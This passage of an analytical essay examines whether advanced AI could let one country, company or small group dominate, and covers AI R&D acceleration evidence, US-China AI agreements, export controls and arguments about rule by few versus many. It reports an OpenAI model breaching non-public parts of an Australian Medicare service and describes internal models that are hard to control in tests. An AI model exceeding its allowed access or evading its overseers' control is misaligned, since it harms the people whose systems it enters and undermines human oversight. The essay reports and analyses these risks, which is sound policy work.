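The larger economy starts out growing 20 percent a year and the smaller one 10 percent. By the fourth year the rates are 100 percent and 17 percent. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after five years, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before energy, materials or something else runs short. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

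The table also assumes that the two economies don't interact. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc affects their growth. Suppose the leader and three other countries each start with an output of 1, and the other three trade freely enough to grow like one economy of 3. After three years, the three together produce 30, while the leader on its own produces 1.43.

A country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AGI could close that gap, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 to 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start outgrowing the rest of the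 world sooner.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would shrink its economy. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third. A leading country with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would be back to its old size in about 19 months. Because it could recover so quickly without trade, it might only have to threaten a break to get terms that kept it ahead. But a break might not reduce every country's output equally. A leading country that lost Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips could suffer much more than a country that had few AI data centres to supply.

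Davidson's biggest doubt is about technology spreading to other countries. If the smaller economy in the table could instantly copy everything the larger one invented, and so grow at the same rate, it would reach 5 instead of 1.67 after four years. Copying AI has been fairly easy so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar models much easier to reproduce.

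Businesses in the leading country would also want to sell their technology abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots. Once the robots were in Germany, engineers there could study them and the German government could tax the factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies and citizens richer.

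Very fast progress might make copying less useful. If a rival needed six months to take apart and reproduce a new robot, and the leader's technology advanced in those six months as much as it once did in decades, the copy would be obsolete by the time it was finished. But copying would speed up too if the rival had AI almost as good as the leader's. Copying therefore protects other countries less the further their AI lags behind the leader's.

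Members of a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might also worry that part of the bloc would later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no group try it in the first place. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together anyway, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop parts of the economy from breaking away.

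Despite these objections, Davidson thinks a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had over half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, acted as one and worked hard to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the likeliest candidate is a US-led bloc that extended today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. Another is a small group that had seized the leading country in a coup, since it could use obedient AI to stop profitable exports. It might then dominate other countries too.

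A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's machinery could double itself every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, Davidson's original estimate for the period just after AGI, it would be worth only about $1.7 trillion. He later came to see faster doubling as more plausible, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world. A government would also have strong security reasons to step in.

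Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention by other states, a large omission. Before one country's economy outgrows the rest of the world's, rivals could impose an embargo, sabotage data centres or go to war. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, even a state with 98 percent of world output could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. But it could still make that rival irrelevant to most decisions, for example by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

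### What outsiders learned in 2026

Several of these arguments assume an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very fast because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The best public evidence on whether one has begun comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff examined internal performance data, computing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

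They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. Progress on messier tasks without clear answers may differ.

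Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the project, estimated the size of that increase. AI models improve because of better methods and more training compute. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

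Cotra rounds this up to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. Both figures are estimates, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without human help.

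Much of the evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra, the removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence.

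Outsiders who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included. METR saw data on those models but, as Lorica notes, did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

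Even a company's own warnings can come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic first told investors that it might "imminently" meet another threshold, for dramatically faster progress due to AI. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

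These findings are good evidence that people with exclusive access to the newest models can use them to do research faster, but much weaker evidence that one company will leave the others behind. If a competitor is six months behind Anthropic and both companies double their pace, the competitor is still six months behind, but those six months now contain as much progress as a year used to. If only Anthropic doubles its pace, after one year its lead equals 18 months of progress at the old rate. METR studied only one company, so its assessment can't show which of these is happening.

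Anthropic has also limited who can use its strongest models. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By June, the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

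Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government took over the decision by ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

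Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview after the US order, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic still limited a later version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

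A company decided which 200 or so organisations could use a powerful capability, and a government then overruled it in one evening, neither needing Europe's consent. But the episode is poor evidence that exclusive access brings political power. The participants used Mythos to repair software, and many of them compete with one another, so no small group had exclusive access. The government's order also suggests that an AI company's control over its own models still depends on what its government allows.

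Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most powerful models for themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But there is public evidence that the stronger models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

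Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

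If the companies do keep such models internal, a few people could end up with exclusive access because of caution rather than ambition. The public would be safer from misuse by outsiders but less protected from the people who could still use the models. Mills describes the idea of letting outsiders benefit through finished products in fields such as science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits, but the company would still decide what the model could do for them.

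Mills's report also gives a reason to doubt that exclusive access would bring much power soon. Her sources say the strongest models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. An executive who can't reliably control an AI system would be foolish to depend on it to serve as a loyal army or civil service.

### A deal or a scramble for power

A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead has a reason to negotiate early, while it still has something to offer. It also has a reason to race or, as Mueller warned, to attack. 80,000 Hours warns that a similar "scramble for power" could start within a country, because people who believe others are about to seize power may try to seize it first.

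Negotiation has one large advantage, which is that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose if a small group took control. Suppose five powerful actors have equal chances of winning a struggle for control, the winner takes everything, and the struggle destroys a quarter of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 15 percent of the original value from a struggle, so an agreement that guarantees each of them 20 percent is better for all five.

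Such an agreement is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win. An actor that pulls far enough ahead will refuse an equal share, just as a state would in a race with another state. The leader is more likely to keep any deal if it still needs the others' factories, chips or workers.

If secrecy keeps Anthropic's competitors and foreign governments from seeing the most informative evidence about its progress, they have to guess how much time they have left to negotiate. Some may panic over rumours, and others may wait too long. Even full information about the economy might not help much at first. In the growth example, the larger economy's share rises only from 67 to 69 percent in the first year. The smaller country has the most bargaining power then, but its government could easily mistake the change for an ordinary good year for its rival.

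## What have governments agreed on AI so far, and who was at the table?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, which could reduce guesswork on both sides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) that Bessent wanted greater openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". No other government took part. Together the two countries have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute and just over a fifth of its people.

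The agreement grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism the two countries use for economic and trade talks. An earlier, separate AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, never had a second round. Linking AI to trade means the same officials meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

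### One agreement in two versions

The United States and China each published a summary of what they had agreed on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of its eight items. It calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", schedules the next exchange "in November 2026", and describes the channel as one for "AI incidents".

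The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry neither used it nor mentioned agreeing to it. President Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He seems to use it for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The difference in terms could still matter in a dispute. If an ordinary Chinese model disabled an American hospital's computers, that would plainly be an AI incident, but officials could argue about whether it was a "super intelligence" incident.

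EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement from either government on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what each side should do after a warning. Bessent had spoken of incidents that could affect national security, which narrows the range only a little. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

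An example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a government finds foreign AI agents in its military networks 100 times, and 90 of these intrusions are accidents and 10 are attacks. If the other government warns it about 80 percent of the accidents (72) and none of the attacks, 28 intrusions come without a warning, and 36 percent of those are attacks. If the other government warns it about only 20 percent of the accidents, 82 intrusions come without a warning, and only 12 percent of those are attacks.

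A warning is reassuring, but the more reliable the channel is, the more alarming it is to receive no warning. If one government considers an accident too small to report, the other could mistake it for an attack. A government planning an attack could also send a false warning, so neither side is likely to trust the channel completely.

A government can also report only what it knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a company took that long to tell Washington about a similar breach in China, Washington would have nothing to report through the channel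 for the first three months.

The channel could still be worth having. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder progress.

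### The November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the trip, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models. Two days before the meeting, the governments still hadn't announced a separate date for the AI dialogue. The leaders' conversation therefore seems to have been the promised exchange, or at least the only part of it with a publicly reported result.

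Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said more narrowly that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The broader version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the narrower one would let a general approve an operation and leave the rest to machines.

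In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either version of the new understanding goes further, but the evidence for it comes from one side. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is Xi's proposal, not a joint commitment. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's Foreign Ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

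BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports more than this, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese government mentioned "minimum guardrails", so the phrase deserves little weight. The two leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and nothing in the Shenzhen accounts suggests he had changed his mind.

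### Arrangements with more members

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the evidence about AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states and scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and both cover only non-military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

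The United States objects to the whole idea of global rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

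China takes the opposite position in public. Asked whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough for global AI governance, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In November, after reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed an AI declaration, another spokesperson criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" (界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)), three days before Xi discussed AI bilaterally with Trump.

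AI companies sometimes have better access to UN bodies than most governments do. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Council has 15 members, so the other 178 UN member states had no vote there.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only treaty in this group. Its Framework Convention on AI requires countries that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it, including the United States, Japan and Canada, but China did not. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 but had not taken effect by the end of 2025 because too few signatories had ratified it. It needs five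 ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

Even once it is in force, the convention would limit frontier developers only loosely. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each country decides how to deal with other companies. It also exempts national security and defence. The United States signed the convention under Biden but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by it.

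Governments have signed declarations at a series of summits, but none is legally binding. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, but China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

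Both powers were back for the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration. It devotes much more space than Bletchley's to access, skills and economic growth, and everything in it is voluntary. The number of signatories tripled in a little over two years, while the focus moved away from catastrophic risks. This history counts against the idea that the United States avoids large gatherings as such, since it seems to have had no difficulty joining one that required so little.

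The national AI safety institutes do more technical work. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union founded an international network of them in San Francisco in November 2024. Members run joint tests of AI models and compare their methods. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It can't compel a company to hand over a model. China isn't a member, so the institutes' testing methods reach Chinese developers only through publication or talks like the ones Bessent described.

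The European Union's AI Act has much more force. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. It applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, although neither country's government agreed to it. A company can avoid these duties by staying out of the European market, and the Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military or national-security purposes. It is still the clearest case of states with little AI compute imposing duties on the companies that have most of it.

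### The export controls of late 2026

While they negotiated, each government restricted what the other could buy. China acted first, on 16 October, with a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model overseas but could still let foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

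The American rule covers advanced AI chips that Chinese companies use remotely. It requires a licence for such chips in any data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to these chips entirely.

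A restriction like this can be useful in bargaining because the country that imposed it can offer to lift it. In the earlier example, where racing carries a 0.2 chance of ruin, suppose the rule raises the American chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9. China's expected value from a race then falls from 0.16 to 0.08. The United States could offer to lift the rule in return for, say, inspections of Chinese data centres. But lifting it would lower the American expected value by the same 0.08 that China regains, so the exchange makes sense only if the inspections make both countries safer. The restriction strengthens the American bargaining position but doesn't increase the gains from a deal.

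China also has to believe that the offer is real, and American officials have given it little reason to. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead and that the chip restrictions were being put in place. If the restrictions are meant to preserve that lead, no Chinese concession will get them lifted, so they give the United States no leverage. Any leverage may also shrink with time. Bessent noted that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind.

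China's draft gives it less to bargain with, because American companies don't depend on the Chinese models that would need a licence, and the open models that many people abroad have already downloaded are exempt. Rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, give China more leverage. It restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and supplies were still being negotiated at the Washington summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This suggests that export controls can keep a rival negotiating, at least when it has no quick substitute.

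The damage to trust is harder to measure. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that analysts expect new chip curbs, among other things, to test the truce. In the assurance game, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, and a new restriction on the day of a summit is evidence that the rival is still racing. However, Xi went ahead with the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Both governments may have learned to treat export controls and diplomacy separately.

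Export controls on models could eventually help the two countries cooperate. China's commerce ministry listed preventing misuse as one aim of its draft. If both governments licensed exports of the most dangerous models, they would have the means to carry out an agreement to keep those models from everyone else, much as the nuclear powers did with bomb technology.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Does it bind the holders of most compute? |
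|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 2 states | Political promise to talk and to warn | Both take part, but neither accepts a limit |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Advisory | No, and the United States opposed the panel |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and 2 organisations | Voluntary | No, though both powers endorsed it |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly European states, with some from elsewhere | Binding on states that ratify | No. The United States has only signed, and China has done neither |
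| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Technical cooperation | No. The United States belongs, China doesn't |
| EU AI Act | 27 states | Binding, with fines | Yes, for companies selling models in the EU |
| US chip rule | 1 state | Binding | Only in what companies may supply to Chinese customers |
| China's draft export controls | 1 state | Registration now, licences once final | Only in what Chinese companies may export |

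The only binding arrangements are those that a few states decide or that the most powerful states have not joined. Of these arrangements, the US and Chinese governments are each bound only by their own rules.

The table fits better with the idea that the leading powers do too well without an agreement to give up much for one, and so will join a group of any size if it requires almost nothing of them, than with the view that the strong agree only among themselves. If the strong did agree only among themselves, the two powers would save their real concessions for each other, and the two-member arrangement should contain the most substantial promises. It contains a promise to talk, a promise to warn and, if Bessent's account is right, an unwritten principle about weapons. Both powers have also endorsed declarations backed by many more countries.

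China's support for the UN could be an exception, but it is hard to know how much that support means. A country that is behind gains from rules that bind the leader, and China has many more supporters on this question in the General Assembly than the United States does. China can also call for a strong UN role without much risk, because American opposition makes such a role unlikely. Willingness to accept inspections would be a better test, and Chatham House reports that China won't accept inspections of model weights and training.

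### Why the two powers agreed to anything

Recent accidents and warnings may explain the agreement's timing better than the distribution of power does, since compute was just as concentrated a year earlier. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman also slowed OpenAI's development. The form of the agreement also suggests that officials had incidents in mind. OpenAI's call for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure probably came too late to prompt Bessent's proposal. ABC News dates the call to the week of the summit, and Bessent had announced his proposal on the Sunday before.

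Domestic politics is another possible explanation. Trump was six weeks from the midterm elections, many American voters were angry about data centres, and leaders need results to announce from a state visit. A hotline places no burden on American AI companies, so no one at home had much reason to block it. The other results included coal purchases and tariff cuts, which have clear beneficiaries in the United States. Xi benefits simply from having an American president treat China as one of two AI powers. Berkowitz similarly wrote that, with the pact, the United States acknowledges China as serious competition.

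Of the possible explanations, mutual fear offers the most hope of further agreement. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also professed the value of AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump said in the same month as the summit that "whoever wins with AI wins". A leader who believes that can still want a way to reach the other government in an emergency. Fear of this strength would lead the two governments to agree on an emergency channel but not on training, chips or deployment, which is what happened.

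If fear were the main reason, the two governments would probably have settled the channel's threshold and staff quickly, because doing so takes little effort and would help in any crisis. Seven weeks after the announcement, they had published neither. This suggests that the summit was a stronger motive than the danger, but the evidence is weak because governments often keep crisis communication procedures secret. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a public definition of an incident would be a small sign that they want the channel to work.

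The definition would still cover only two countries. If another American model broke into an Australian government service, the agreement would not require anyone to tell Australia.

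## Would rule by a few be worse than rule by many?

The American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents within a week after the American proposal was announced. All 193 UN members could hardly have agreed that quickly. Australia had no say, which seems unfair, but speed may matter more than fairness if a disaster is close. People who want few deciders mostly fear that somebody reckless will cause a catastrophe before anyone can intervene, while those who want many mostly fear that whoever takes control will abuse it and never give it back.

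### One mistake among ten careful actors

Suppose ten companies can each release the same kind of AI model, and releasing it would do more harm than good. All ten care only about the public good, but each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that all ten decide correctly is about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 percent. With one company the risk would be 5 percent, and with fifty it would be about 92 percent.

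*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement. The most optimistic party then decides for all of them, and in a larger group that party is more likely to be wrong. One of the paper's examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew and all four kept secret. In the late 1970s, staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the design together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

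The unilateralist's curse is worst when the harm isn't obvious. If a party's typical error is as large as the harm itself, the party has a 16 percent chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one. With four such parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. If the harm is twice the typical error, those figures fall to 2 and 9 percent.

The curse is a good reason to stop parties from acting alone, but a weak reason to put one of them in charge, because a vote would work much better. If the ten companies released the model only when a majority approved, at least six would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is about three in a million. A single decider would still be wrong 5 percent of the time. The calculation is correct only if the companies' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely because they use similar tests and read the same research. If all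 ten always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 5 percent whether they acted alone, voted, or left the decision to one company.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If each of ten governments has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, and any of them can veto it, the treaty has a 40 percent chance of failing.

Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where three parties are able to take some step. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally better than a vote among the three. The same objection would apply if the American and Chinese governments decided together to build superintelligence.

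Deferring to a group has drawbacks too. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to do so, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such independent action in general. Bostrom and colleagues accept that independent action may have done more good than harm overall, but they warn that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. A party that knows about the curse can choose to act only when the benefit looks large. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of four parties should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as its typical error.

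### An invention that anyone could misuse

The unilateralist's curse can arise from honest mistakes alone, but *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also considers people who want to cause harm. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make them, because any clever student could then have destroyed a city.

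According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global problems that involve vital security interests, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means at least 15 percent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

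Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Stopping all of them might take near-total surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones monitored by AI. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. States would also need strong global governance to restrain one another. He notes that, in theory, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone else.

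If the hypothesis is true, this is a much better argument for rule by a few than the unilateralist's curse is. A vote among ten careful companies can't protect anyone from 8,000 people who ignore its result. But Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't claim that surveillance or world government would be good on balance. He warns that a world government might fall under the control of a harmful ideology or interest group and never allow experiments that could reveal something better. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

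Having fewer frontier AI developers might only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because open models follow the frontier within months. The delay could still give defenders time to prepare.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

Past tyrannies ended because dictators died, armies changed sides, or other countries did better and people noticed. AI could weaken all of these checks if rulers no longer needed partners or citizens. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

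The estimate relies heavily on intuition, so nonplus's comparison of the routes is probably more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government.

A well-meaning ruler can make mistakes too. If each of ten countries has a 20 percent chance of adopting a disastrous economic policy, about two of them will, and the other eight will show them what works. If a world government with the same 20 percent chance adopts such a policy, everyone suffers and no other country can show that an alternative works. The advantage of variety disappears if a mistake can't be contained. If a disaster in any one of the ten countries would destroy them all, and their mistakes are independent, the risk is 89 percent with ten governments and 20 percent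 with one.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argues that history clearly favours plural societies, which have been more resilient and have done most for people's freedom and well-being. He concludes that anyone who wants to centralise AI must supply extremely strong evidence. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentration of power the greatest risk. His historical argument is persuasive for ordinary politics but less so for a technology that could destroy every society at once, because the strongest evidence of that danger would be the catastrophe.

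### Why different moral views can gain from trade

A dictator who never made a factual mistake might still have bad values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought doubts that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would work out what was right and do it, as some readers had expected. Advisers could correct factual errors, but people who start from different values and reflect on them in different ways may still end up with very different values. A dictator might also prefer advisers who help carry out existing plans to advisers who question those plans.

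If people continue to disagree, they can still trade. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups competing to control the future. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so its expected value is 50. If they instead agreed to keep the animals that the ecologists value most and reduce suffering among the rest, each side might value the outcome at 60.

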